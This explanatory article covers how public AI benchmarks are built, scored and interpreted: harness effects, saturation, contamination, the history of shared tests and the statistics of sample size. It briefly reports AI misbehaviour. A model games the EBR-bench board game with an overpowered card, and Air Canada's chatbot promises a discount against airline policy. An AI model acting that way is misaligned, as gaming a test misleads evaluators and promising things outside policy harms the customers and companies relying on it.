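# What public AI evaluations are for: measuring progress and exposing limitations

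## What a public AI evaluation is

A public AI evaluation is a test of an artificial intelligence system whose results anyone can read. A company, university group or government agency gives the system a set of tasks, scores its responses and publishes the results, usually as a percentage. The questions may stay secret. Most of the systems tested today are large language models, which generate text in reply to text. Developers quote the results when they release a model. The scores also guide decisions about deployment and regulation, as *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out.

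Most public evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The test set is the collection of questions or problems that count towards the score, and the scoring rule turns each response into points. A harness, which consists of software, instructions and tools, connects the model to the questions. Many benchmarks also have a human baseline, which is people's score on the same tasks, and a leaderboard, which is a public ranking of systems. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also lists a standard training set as part of a benchmark. In older machine-learning benchmarks, every entrant's system learned from this set. Developers of language models instead assemble their own training data, much of it from the web, and test questions can end up in it.

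### From a question to a percentage

Suppose a benchmark consists of 200 multiple-choice science questions. One asks what happens to the pressure in a rigid sealed flask of gas when it is heated from 300 to 600 kelvin. The options are that it (A) halves, (B) stays the same, (C) doubles or (D) quadruples, and the answer key lists C. This question is invented and is easier than most real ones.

The harness pastes the question into a template, which might instruct the model to think step by step and finish with a line containing only the letter of its answer. It also fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Then it sends the text to the model, usually over the internet. The model writes a few lines of working and ends with C. A short pattern-matching routine finds the letter, compares it with the answer key and records one point. If the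 model had written only "the pressure doubles", the routine might have found no letter and recorded a zero. After 200 questions the model has 152 points, and the evaluator publishes a score of 76%.

Evaluators make these choices differently even on simple tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, compared four implementations of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with 198 questions. Their instructions were worded differently, and their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. The average score of gpt-oss, an open model, ranged from 74% to 80% when Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature. With so few questions, chance alone could explain that spread.

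The invented test has the same problem. The standard error of a 76% score on 200 questions is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so a 95% range runs from roughly 70% to 82%. A leaderboard would place a rival model at 79% higher for answering six more questions correctly. Although 76% is the exact share of those 200 questions that the model got right, it is an uncertain estimate of how the model handles science questions of that kind, and it is useful as an estimate only if the 200 are a fair sample.

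The harness matters more when the model has to take actions rather than answer questions. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems, the system changes a program's code and the scoring rule runs tests on the result. The harness also supplies the model's tools. Epoch AI reports that switching harnesses changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model. More than two dozen harnesses exist, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, and scores on nominally the same test can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found conflicting scores for a single model on MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, and traced the conflict to different harnesses.

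*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partial remedy in the form of a shared format that records the settings next to the score. IBM Research reports that, in the project's database, model providers disclosed important settings such as temperature less than a quarter of the time.

Human baselines also depend on how they are measured. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, reports that every task was solved by at least two people within two attempts. People can therefore solve every task, but one person attempting the whole set would not necessarily score 100%.

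### What evaluators publish and what they hold back

An evaluator can publish the questions, answers and results, or only the results. Publishing the questions lets outsiders rerun the test and find mistakes in it. According to Aspen Digital's public primer *Benchmarks 101* (2025), researchers judged that about 30% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a graduate-level test, had wrong or unsupportable answers. But publishing the questions also lets developers tune their systems to the test, intentionally or not.

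ARC Prize deals with this by splitting its tasks into sets. Anyone can download the public tasks. The official leaderboard uses a semi-private set. Testing a commercial model means sending these tasks to the provider's servers, so ARC Prize requires the provider to agree not to retain any data, though it concedes that some leakage is still possible. The foundation keeps a separate private set for its prize competition, and a small number of trusted parties have access to it.

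An older result supports keeping some tasks hidden. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that the program that won a 2020 contest on the first version of the puzzles scored 39% on the public tasks and 17% on the semi-private ones when the foundation reran it. The public tasks are somewhat easier, so ARC Prize now allows a gap of ten points, but a gap of 22 points suggests that the program's design suited the public tasks in particular. The drawback of hidden tasks is that readers cannot inspect them and must trust whoever keeps them.

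### Headroom, saturation, contamination and construct validity

Headroom is the difference between the best current score and the highest score a test allows. If the best model scores 76% on the invented science test, 24 points remain. Errors in the answer key reduce the headroom. If the key is wrong for ten of the 200 questions, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score about 95%.

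A test is saturated when leading systems score so high that it no longer separates them, for example if five models all score between 95% and 96% on those 200 questions. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling implied by scores so far. Five models bunched at 20% would meet only the first condition, and the researchers call that stagnation.

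To measure the bunching, they divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best score by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the leaders are inseparable. By this index, nearly half of the 60 benchmarks they studied showed saturation. That result depends heavily on their decision to use the square root of the number of questions in the error formula, instead of the number itself, so that very large tests would not dominate. For a test with 400 questions, a top score of 92% and a fifth-best score of 88%, the index is about 0.84 with the square root, which they class as high saturation, and about 0.03 with the full 400, which they class as low. The order of the benchmarks deserves more trust than the "nearly half" figure, because their own sensitivity check found that the order barely changed between the two versions, while only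 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. For example, Orr and Kang (2024) report in *AI as a Sport* that a dataset commonly used to train language models contained evaluation examples from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. A model with web access can get the same unearned help during the test if it finds a site that hosts the answers.

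Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. Aspen Digital recounts that many AI systems for diagnosing skin disease scored highly on a standard image collection, but performed significantly worse on darker skin when researchers used a different benchmark that separated results by skin tone. The first scores were accurate for the images tested, but they were a poor measure of how well the systems diagnosed skin disease in everyone.

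### Where shared tests came from

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, several American laboratories were trying to make computers read handwriting, and each tested its method on its own samples. Highleyman and Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. They then tested other people's methods on them. Orr and Kang write that one method, for which its inventors had recorded 78.4% accuracy, was 19.6% accurate on these characters. Highleyman offered to mail the data to anyone who asked, but warned that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine".

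The practice became established because of a funding crisis. DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, had spent millions of dollars on AI in the 1960s with few conditions, and the results disappointed. John Pierce of Bell Labs complained that researchers in the field behaved "like mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers". Funding for speech recognition and translation dried up in the 1970s. It returned in 1986 under Charles Wayne, a DARPA manager, who required every group to work on the same defined task with the same data and to have its results scored by a neutral agency, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The speech programme produced TIMIT, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook history, describes as an influential speech recognition benchmark.

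The common test let funders see whether their money was buying progress without taking the recipients' word for it. The report of a December 1988 meeting, the *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems*, describes research groups that could compare a system only with its own earlier performance, because the field had no agreed test sets. A shared test let them compare themselves with one another and find out quickly whether a change had helped. Some researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade. But Orr and Kang note that laboratories were soon testing their own systems every hour, and some groups joined the evaluations without DARPA funding.

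In *Automatic language and information processing*, Sparck Jones (2001) acknowledged the claim that DARPA's evaluations had significantly raised performance, but observed that such controlled laboratory tests rested on very strong assumptions. NIST still runs evaluations, and in July it announced a programme that tests volunteers' models on hidden data, at first in quantum science, genomics and public safety (NIST, 2026). In the programme's *FAQs*, NIST promises to make results public but cautions against expecting similar performance on new data and tasks.

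Companies also adopted the format. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations. The contest had a public leaderboard and a private test set. A team reached the target in 2009, but Netflix never used the winning system because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work.

The best-known success came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose organisers ran a yearly image-recognition contest from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet, an early example of deep learning, achieved an error rate so low that *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats it as the widely acknowledged start of the field's turn to deep learning. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson, in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls that deep learning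 had carried a stigma, and that sceptics began to change their minds only when it did strikingly well on a test they already knew and understood. The contest format also contributed to the success. *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) points to similar challenges in earlier decades that took face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor to human-level performance with quite different techniques.

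### What public tests look like now

The number of tests has since grown rapidly. Wang (2026), in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, searched the preprint server arXiv for papers that introduce or substantially update a reusable test for language models and systems built on them, and found 14,767 from January 2022 to August 2026. There were 160 in 2022, 2,735 in 2024 and 5,734 in the first eight months of 2026. From the first eight months of 2024 to the same period in 2026, papers with tests in healthcare and biomedicine rose from 174 to 736, in finance and business from 102 to 667, and in cybersecurity from 51 to 388.

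| Share of papers, January–August | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System acts through tools or in a software environment | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| System receives feedback while it works | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Test has a fixed set of tasks or starting points | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Scoring uses reference answers or a set metric | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scoring runs the output or checks its effects | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| A language model does the scoring | 25.8% | 40.3% |
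| People do the scoring | 9.8% | 4.7% |

One paper can fall into several rows. The use of a fixed list of tasks has hardly changed, but what a model does with each task has changed a good deal, and another model increasingly grades the work. Wang worries that models that help write and grade tests may share the blind spots of the models being tested.

The table counts papers, not separate benchmarks, and does not measure how many people use each benchmark. A language model sorted the papers. Wang checked 100 of the included papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how accurately the model had labelled their designs. An error rate of 5% in each year would not erase the large shifts in the table, but it might account for the small change in fixed task sets.

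Some tests in that collection are meant to rank models from one release to the next, and others are meant to catch a particular kind of mistake. The results of both appear as a percentage beside a model's name. To interpret that percentage, readers need to know why the test was made and what the person quoting the score is using it to show.

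## What evaluations are for, and the two kinds of test

*Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 125 papers and finds three main motives for testing AI systems: comparison, understanding and assurance. Suppose a hospital wants software that turns doctors' dictation into written notes. Its managers need to compare two products. An engineer at one of the suppliers wants to understand why the software garbles drug names. The hospital's safety officer wants assurance, meaning evidence that the software will behave acceptably under stated conditions, for example that it almost never changes a dose when the ward is noisy.

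Comparison also includes measuring each generation of systems against the last and checking whether a system could replace or assist a person. Burden and colleagues sorted the papers into six "paradigms", families of studies with similar goals, methods and assumptions.

| Paradigm | Share of papers | Usual motive | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 57% | Comparison | Give every system the same tasks and average the scores |
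| Exploratory | 14% | Understanding | Design tasks that check a hypothesis about a system's behaviour |
| Construct-oriented | 12% | Understanding | Infer an underlying ability from the pattern of responses |
| "Evals" | 10% | Assurance or understanding | Look for unsafe behaviour, often by trying to provoke it |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 8% | Assurance | Establish limits or guarantees on behaviour |
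| Real-world impact | 3% | Comparison | Run trials with people who use the system |

The shares add up to 104% because a few papers belong to more than one family. They don't reliably show how common each kind of evaluation is in the field, since the researchers chose papers for variety and favoured recent work. The researchers acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. Still, more than half of the papers they collected were benchmarking studies, even though they had looked for unusual work.

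An exploratory study begins with a hunch. One of the survey's examples is *The Reversal Curse*, which reported that language models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to learn that "B is A". The scores mattered only as evidence for or against that hypothesis, so the finding was useful without a ranking of models.

People use these terms less consistently than the table suggests. Many developers call any test an eval, while Burden and colleagues use the word only for safety tests. They also point out that AI developers and regulators run "capability evaluations" to decide whether a system is safe to release, while companies considering buying the system use the same phrase for testing whether it can automate a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" in one place to mean measuring capabilities and in another to mean identifying risks.

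### Averages and extremes

Evaluators cannot describe how a system behaves on every possible input, so they summarise. Burden and colleagues found that benchmarks usually report an average over a set of tasks, whereas safety tests often report an extreme, such as the worst response a tester provoked. An extreme can also be a best case, such as the highest score over several prompts. Some studies instead plot performance against a feature of the task, such as its difficulty, and a few describe individual failures in words.

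The choice of measure can change a result considerably. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent, a model that acts through tools, which succeeds in 75% of its attempts. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42%, while the chance that it succeeds at least once in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Anthropic calls these measures pass^k and pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. A programmer who can check three drafts and keep one that works will care about the 98%, but a company whose agent answers customers will care more about the 42%, because every customer expects a correct answer.

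Both calculations assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every task and that each attempt is independent. If it instead always solved three quarters of the tasks and never solved the rest, all the figures would be 75%. Real agents fall between these two cases, so evaluators cannot work out reliability from a single average and have to run the repeated attempts.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported the model's best scores across effort settings, which control how much work the model puts into an answer. Fortune (2026) quotes the disclaimer: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." A maximum is a reasonable measure of what the model can do, but someone who runs it at one fixed setting should expect scores that are no higher and may well be lower.

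Governments' evaluators choose before testing begins whether to measure the upper limit of a model's ability or its typical performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators measuring the upper limit adjust the prompts over successive runs, so that refusals and misunderstandings do not hide what the model can do. Those measuring typical performance should make sure that the results reflect how the model would perform in practice. In both cases, they should grade every model the same way.

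Averages also usually give every mistake the same weight. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical app that helps blind people identify the groceries in their pantry. Confusing two shapes of pasta would do little harm, but confusing two products when one contains an allergen could put the user in hospital. Both mistakes lower accuracy, the share of correct answers, by the same amount.

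### Good enough, or better than the alternative

Hutchinson and colleagues begin with two questions people ask about a model: whether it is good enough, and whether it is better than some alternative. Answering one does not answer the other. The best of five translation systems may still be too poor for use in court, though even the worst may be fine for reading a menu.

They also separate "learner-centric" from "application-centric" evaluation. A learner-centric evaluation is meant to show whether one learner, the algorithm that produces a model from data, is better than another. An application-centric evaluation is meant to predict what will happen when people use the model in a particular setting. This distinction differs from the categories of Burden and colleagues, who would classify both a researcher comparing two algorithms and a hospital comparing two products as doing comparison.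 The researcher can use a standard dataset, but the hospital needs recordings that resemble those from its own wards.

Evaluations can also have scientific goals, where they support an explanation of something, or engineering goals, where they show whether a model can serve a practical purpose. In 1995, the researcher Hooker drew a similar line between scientific and competitive testing, and argued that competitive testing was not true research. Hutchinson and colleagues think this goes too far, since engineering research has legitimate goals of its own. They seem right, because a contest can establish that a method works before anyone can explain why.

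They read 200 papers published between 2017 and 2021 at conferences on language processing and computer vision to see which goals researchers pursued in practice. Of the 195 that evaluated a model, 175 tested it on data drawn from the same source as its training data. This is a sensible way to compare learning algorithms, but it gives weak evidence about how a model will perform on different data. Only 26 papers gave any error bars. The sample is small and predates most of today's language models, so it documents the field's habits at that time.

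Hutchinson and colleagues recommend reviving a questionnaire that Julia Galliers and Karen Sparck Jones, the critic of DARPA's laboratory tests, published in 1995. Evaluators answer it in writing before designing an evaluation, stating why they want to evaluate the system, whose interests prompted the evaluation, who will use the results and what those people need to find out.

### One test can serve several questions

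Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) is one attempt to list such purposes. The questions cover economics, forecasting and the science of how AI systems learn.

| Question, in brief | Tests or evidence that Epoch AI discusses |
|---|---|
| Can AI do whole jobs as well as narrow tasks? | MirrorCode (rebuilding large software packages), Remote Labor Index (real freelance projects), Andon Café (a café that an AI agent runs) |
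| Is AI improving in the fields likely to have a big economic impact? | Tests of hacking and of operating a computer |
| Is the gap between leading and trailing models similar in every field? | Comparisons across many fields |
| Why do scores on different benchmarks rise together? | The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks |
| Can AI do AI research? | A broad set of research tests, which would be costly to run realistically |
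| Can AI learn on the fly? | EBR-bench, in which models play a board game repeatedly |
| How much does more thinking time help? | Experiments that mostly show diminishing gains |
| Does training by trial and error carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Puzzles from an undisclosed game, and MirrorCode in rarely used programming languages |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematics problems |

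Economists can use MirrorCode to judge whether AI is moving from fixing single bugs to building entire programs, and scientists can use it to compare results across programming languages. Epoch AI reports that models do nearly as well in languages with little training material as in well-documented ones, which suggests that their skill does not depend on training on large amounts of code in the same language.

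The Epoch Capabilities Index also has two uses. Forecasters watch its trend for signs that progress has sped up, which they can do without knowing what the index measures. Scientists want to understand what it measures. Scores in different fields might rise together because models have some general ability, a little like IQ in people, or simply because AI companies work on every field before each release. Epoch AI leaves this open, and the index alone cannot settle it, because scores would rise together in either case.

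### Progress tests and limitation tests

A progress test is designed to compare systems and track their improvement over time, while a limitation test is designed to find or demonstrate a specific weakness. These names are not standard, and some evaluations fit neither kind, such as a trial of whether doctors work faster with an AI assistant.

People who write about benchmarks often don't distinguish between measuring progress and exposing limitations. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), for example, lists identifying performance gaps and driving innovation together as goals. One test can serve both purposes to some extent, but each favors different design choices.

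| | Progress test | Limitation test |
|---|---|---|
| How the makers choose items | They sample an ability broadly, at a range of difficulties | They pick cases that should trigger or isolate one weakness |
| What evaluators report | An average for each system, often in a ranking | Examples of failure, the failure rate on the chosen cases, or the gap between those cases and ordinary ones |
| What a high score shows | The system often succeeds on tasks like the sampled ones | These cases did not trigger the weakness |
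| What a low score shows | The system is behind its rivals or far from the top of the scale, for reasons that the score does not identify | The system has the weakness under the test's conditions, provided that the items are valid |
| How long the test stays useful | Until it is saturated | As long as new systems might have the weakness |

Most of the other differences come from the choice of tasks. The makers of a progress test need tasks that some systems pass and others fail. They also want representative tasks, since people will use the average score to estimate performance on untested ones. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks in these terms, and adds that people often also treat them as evidence of broader capabilities.

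A representative sample is an inefficient way to look for a rare weakness. Suppose the dictation software makes a serious error in one note out of every thousand. A random sample of 200 notes would contain no such errors with a probability of 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A tester who suspects that the errors involve drugs with similar names would do far better to write 200 notes full of such drugs. The software might then fail on 60% of them. That would be strong evidence of a weakness and useful to the engineer, but telling the hospital that the software gets 60% of notes wrong would overstate the error rate by a factor of several hundred.

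The same choice of items limits what a high score can show. If the software transcribes all 200 of the tester's notes correctly, it can handle those drug names. It may still make mistakes with doses or an unfamiliar accent, and the tester has hardly any evidence about either.

Low scores on a progress test are hard to diagnose. A model that gets 30% on a broad medical exam might lack knowledge, misread long questions or reach the length limit before finishing its answer. A good limitation test narrows the possible causes by holding other factors constant. It does not need a wide range of difficulty, because its main purpose is not to rank systems.

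A popular progress test can quickly become too easy. Anthropic notes that models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software problems, rose from 40% to more than 80% in one year. When a limitation test shows that a particular version of a model has a weakness, that finding remains true of that version, but each new model needs its own test. Even after every current system passes, developers may keep the test in case a later change brings the weakness back.

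### What one failure can prove

One valid failure refutes the claim that a system always does X on a certain kind of task, no matter how the tester found the failure or how many successes came before it. But a single failure does not show how often the system fails. A tester who publishes one dangerous response may have found it on the second attempt or the twenty-thousandth.

A high average score on a fair sample of tasks is evidence that the system will usually succeed on similar tasks. It does not rule out failures on other kinds of task, or occasional failures on the same kind. Suppose a system passes all 200 tasks in a random sample. Its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which is the value of p that solves (1 − p)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, using the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 such requests a day would have about 1,500 failures a day.

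For safety tests, Burden and colleagues invoke the maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because a thorough search that finds no problems should make people somewhat more confident that there are none. How much more confident depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one, and nobody knows that probability for improvised attacks on a poorly understood system. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, writing that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

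A single success can also refute a general claim. One good theorem is enough to disprove the claim that AI cannot contribute to research mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls recent results like this an "existence proof". They show that AI can make highly significant contributions, but estimating how often it will requires a sample of attempts.

Showing that a model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it does not always do it. A model that fails nine times out of ten can do the task, though unreliably, and one that fails every time may succeed with better instructions or tools. The programmer Simon Willison points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that OpenAI supplied. The lower score therefore did not measure the most the model could do.

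A failing score must also reflect a real failure by the model. In one test Anthropic describes, its model Opus 4.5 had to deal with a flight booking. The model used a loophole in the airline's policy to find the customer a better solution than the test's makers had in mind, and the scoring rule marked it wrong. Anthropic also warns that when a leading model fails a task in all hundred attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, the instructions might leave out where to save a file, while the scoring program looks for it in one particular place.

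*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) discusses a case in which Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a passenger a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. The chatbot presumably ran on a GPT model, and GPT-3.5 had come close to the best available scores on a large set of general benchmarks. Saxon and colleagues doubt that anyone could have predicted the mistake from those scores. A targeted test might have caught the mistake, since a developer could go through the policy line by line and try to get the chatbot to break each rule.

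The incident disproves any claim that the chatbot always followed policy, and it shows that a single mistake can matter legally, whatever the chatbot's average accuracy. But it doesn't show how many other passengers got wrong answers. Someone deciding whether chatbots are worse than human staff would need that number for both.

### Hard cases

A very difficult exam can look like a limitation test, because early models score close to zero. But such a score does not pick out a specific weakness. Most people would also score close to zero on research-level mathematics, and a model's failures could come from gaps in its knowledge, slips in algebra or a lack of ideas. If the makers chose hard questions to leave headroom for later systems, the exam is a progress test that is waiting for its subjects to improve. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, has already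 gone through that cycle. In September OpenAI announced in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on it. (Humanity's Last Exam is a harder case, since its makers chose questions that models had got wrong.)

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI chose problems that mathematicians had seriously tried and failed to solve. A model that solves none of them has done no worse than those mathematicians, so a score of zero is poor evidence of a weakness specific to AI. Each solution, however, adds to human knowledge. Epoch AI accepts only problems whose solutions a computer can check, so a score provides little evidence of a model's ability in mathematics where a person has to judge whether an argument is any good.

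A robustness leaderboard mixes the two kinds of test more thoroughly. Robustness is how well a system keeps working when something irrelevant changes, such as the wording of a question. For example, an evaluator might take 200 questions, add typing errors and rank models on the altered set. Model A might score 90% on the originals and 80% with the errors, while Model B scores 78% and 76%.

Model A scores higher on the rewritten questions, so it is probably the better choice for a user with messy text. But Model B is more robust, because the typing errors lower its score by only two points, against ten for Model A. Ranking by the drop alone would also be a mistake, because a program that guesses at random among four options would score about 25% on both sets and come top. The leaderboard uses the items of a limitation test but reports results like a progress test, so readers need to see both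 scores for each model to use it for either purpose. Burden and colleagues found real tests that similarly mix categories. In one, researchers used language models to write a large, standardised set of questions for checking safety.

The third case is a test that every system fails today and that its makers keep so they will notice when one starts to pass. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience. A model plays the opening segment of the board game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly, takes notes and tries to complete as many of 21 objectives as it can. Epoch AI chose an obscure game so that models would not know it from training, and one with little spatial reasoning so that weak vision would not explain a poor result. An experienced human player had completed 20 objectives. The leading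 models scored far lower, and their scores stayed roughly flat over up to 30 playthroughs.

That is a limitation test. It isolates one weakness, and the human result shows that the task is possible. Epoch AI also described the test as a tool for detecting "if and when that changes", and warned that, as with any negative claim about AI, it might have missed a simple way to improve performance.

The warning was sensible, because settings can change the scores considerably. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current description, reports the effect of changing how much text a model could accumulate before the software summarized it. Lowering this threshold raised GPT-5.5's score by 13.3 percentage points, almost three objectives, and cut Claude Fable 5's by 11.9 points. Epoch AI had used the lower threshold at launch, so this setting does not explain GPT-5.5's poor result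 then. But testing Claude Fable 5 at that threshold would have understated its ability.

Benjamin Ou and Avery Yen of Epoch AI report that GPT-6 Astra then reached a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Using the card was legal, and the best human player in Epoch AI's study had also used it, but Epoch AI banned it because it let players skip most of the planning that the benchmark was supposed to measure. An alarm based only on the total score would have gone off in September without showing whether the model had learned from practice or had just found a very good card.

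Epoch AI measured this more directly by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs, eight of them for practice, with its score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately. Around the end of July, the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice, and other leading models were gaining two or three. This is much better evidence that the original weakness has shrunk, although the five-objective gain was the largest and came from only one version of the test.

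Epoch AI introduced EBR-bench with a finding about what AI could not do, but within about three months the test had become a way to track how well AI does the same task. It now has a leaderboard, a chart of scores against release dates and a plan to keep running it until scores saturate. Each model's official score is the better of its last two playthroughs, so the ranking reflects best-case performance.

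### How use changes a test's purpose

Developers deliberately change what a test is used for. Anthropic distinguishes capability evals, which should start with a low pass rate so that a team has something to improve, from regression evals, which should have a pass rate of nearly 100% so that a drop shows an update has broken something. When an agent gets good at the tasks in a capability eval, the team can "graduate" them into the regression suite. The tasks stay the same, but the team now uses them to check whether the agent still does them reliably, rather than whether it can do them at all. Teachers do something similar when they use one exam to plan lessons (formative assessment) and later to award grades (summative assessment).

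Different people can also use the same score in different ways. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, among the model's achievements. A company that wants to find holes in its own software can treat that score as a reason to buy the model, while an official worried about attacks on hospitals can treat it as a warning. Epoch AI names cybersecurity as a field where AI might soon have a large economic impact, and says in the same paragraph that the benchmarks were arguably "ringing alarm bells".

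The new use has to fit how the makers chose the items and ran the test. Moving old tasks into a regression suite is sound because the team draws conclusions only about those tasks, but it should then count how often the agent passes and ignore its best attempt. The official can reasonably take the ExploitBench score as evidence of what the model can do. The score is weaker evidence of what criminals will achieve with the model, since that also depends on safeguards and on the defences of real targets. If a later model scored 40%, the official could not conclude that it was harmless, because a model with a low average can still have a few very damaging successes.

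## How a test measures progress

To measure progress, a test has to give a better system a higher score than a worse one, and keep doing so as systems improve. It needs room for scores to rise, the same conditions for every system, a correct answer key and enough questions to tell a real gain from luck. The ranking should also hold when someone replaces the questions with new ones of the same kind.

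### Headroom

For several years, makers of reasoning benchmarks could write text-only questions that experts could answer within several hours and a computer could grade, and still leave models room to improve. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) declared this approach obsolete, with the science test GPQA as the main example.

Test makers can restore room for scores to rise by changing the usual test design. They can use pictures, set much longer tasks, accept work that people have to judge, or pose problems that no expert can solve. In one picture-based test, Epoch AI staff laid out the parts of some IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The top models scored around 40%. Such tests take more time and money to make, and they may not stay hard for long. On GraphWalks, which tests how well models keep track of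 very long inputs, Claude Mythos scored 80% when earlier models had not reached 40%.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that help a benchmark stay useful. They found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Neither hiding the questions nor asking for open-ended answers instead of multiple choice made a visible difference. Benchmarks put together by experts were less often saturated than others of similar age.

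Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, which is far too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. The researchers also found that larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly built into their index, which falls as a test gets longer even if the gap between the leading models stays the same.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that near-perfect scores on a valid test mean that models have learned the task, so a saturated test has not necessarily failed. Scores can also level off because the test is faulty. OpenAI found that many of the tasks models kept failing on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified had scoring programs that rejected working solutions.

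### Stable conditions and reliable answers

A score from March and a score from October show progress only if the evaluator tested both models in the same way. Changing the harness can reorder the models as well as shift their scores. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its own rankings on 14 benchmarks with those from HELM, an earlier large study. The average rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four. HELM showed the models worked examples before each question and the new study did not, which probably changed how the models formatted their answers. Only three models appeared in both studies, so these correlations are very rough, but they suggest that even a ranking can depend on the instructions.

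Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they may account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, attribute these errors to careless labelling, vague instructions and questions on which reasonable people disagree. One of their examples is whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies that Ed ate a sandwich. Most American English speakers would say it doesn't, but some pedants and regulators have argued that it does. In one study they cite, about 20% of the examples in several datasets that ask whether one sentence implies another were significantly ambiguous.

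Questions on which people disagree can make a model look superhuman. If the answer key records the majority's answer, a model can learn from the training examples to predict what most people say. The people in the human baseline give their own opinions, so the model can outscore every one of them without understanding the sentences any better.

### How many questions a test needs

Bowman and Dahl also want benchmarks to have enough statistical power, the probability of detecting a real difference. They compare a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Each removes 5% of the errors, so someone who cares about reliability might value them equally, but the smaller rise is much harder to detect.

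Suppose an evaluator gives each model its own random sample of questions. If the models are equally good, the evaluator wants only a 5% chance of declaring a difference (5% significance). If the rise is real, the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power). The number of questions per model is then about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance and power. For the rise from 80% to 81%, n is 7.85 × 0.3139 / 0.0001, or about 25,000. For the rise from 98% to 98.1%, it is 7.85 × 0.03824 / 0.000001, or about 300,000.

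That is about 12 times as many questions, whereas Bowman and Dahl put the increase at "two orders of magnitude", or a hundredfold. The gap is ten times smaller, which by itself would require 100 times as many questions. But scores near 100% also vary less from sample to sample, so the term in square brackets shrinks by a factor of about eight, which cancels most of the increase.

Evaluators need far fewer questions if they give both models the same ones and compare the answers question by question, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. An easy set then helps both models, instead of only the one that happened to receive it. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If d is the share of such questions, and p₁ and p₂ are the models' accuracies, the evaluator needs about 7.85 × d / (p₂ − p₁)² questions in total.

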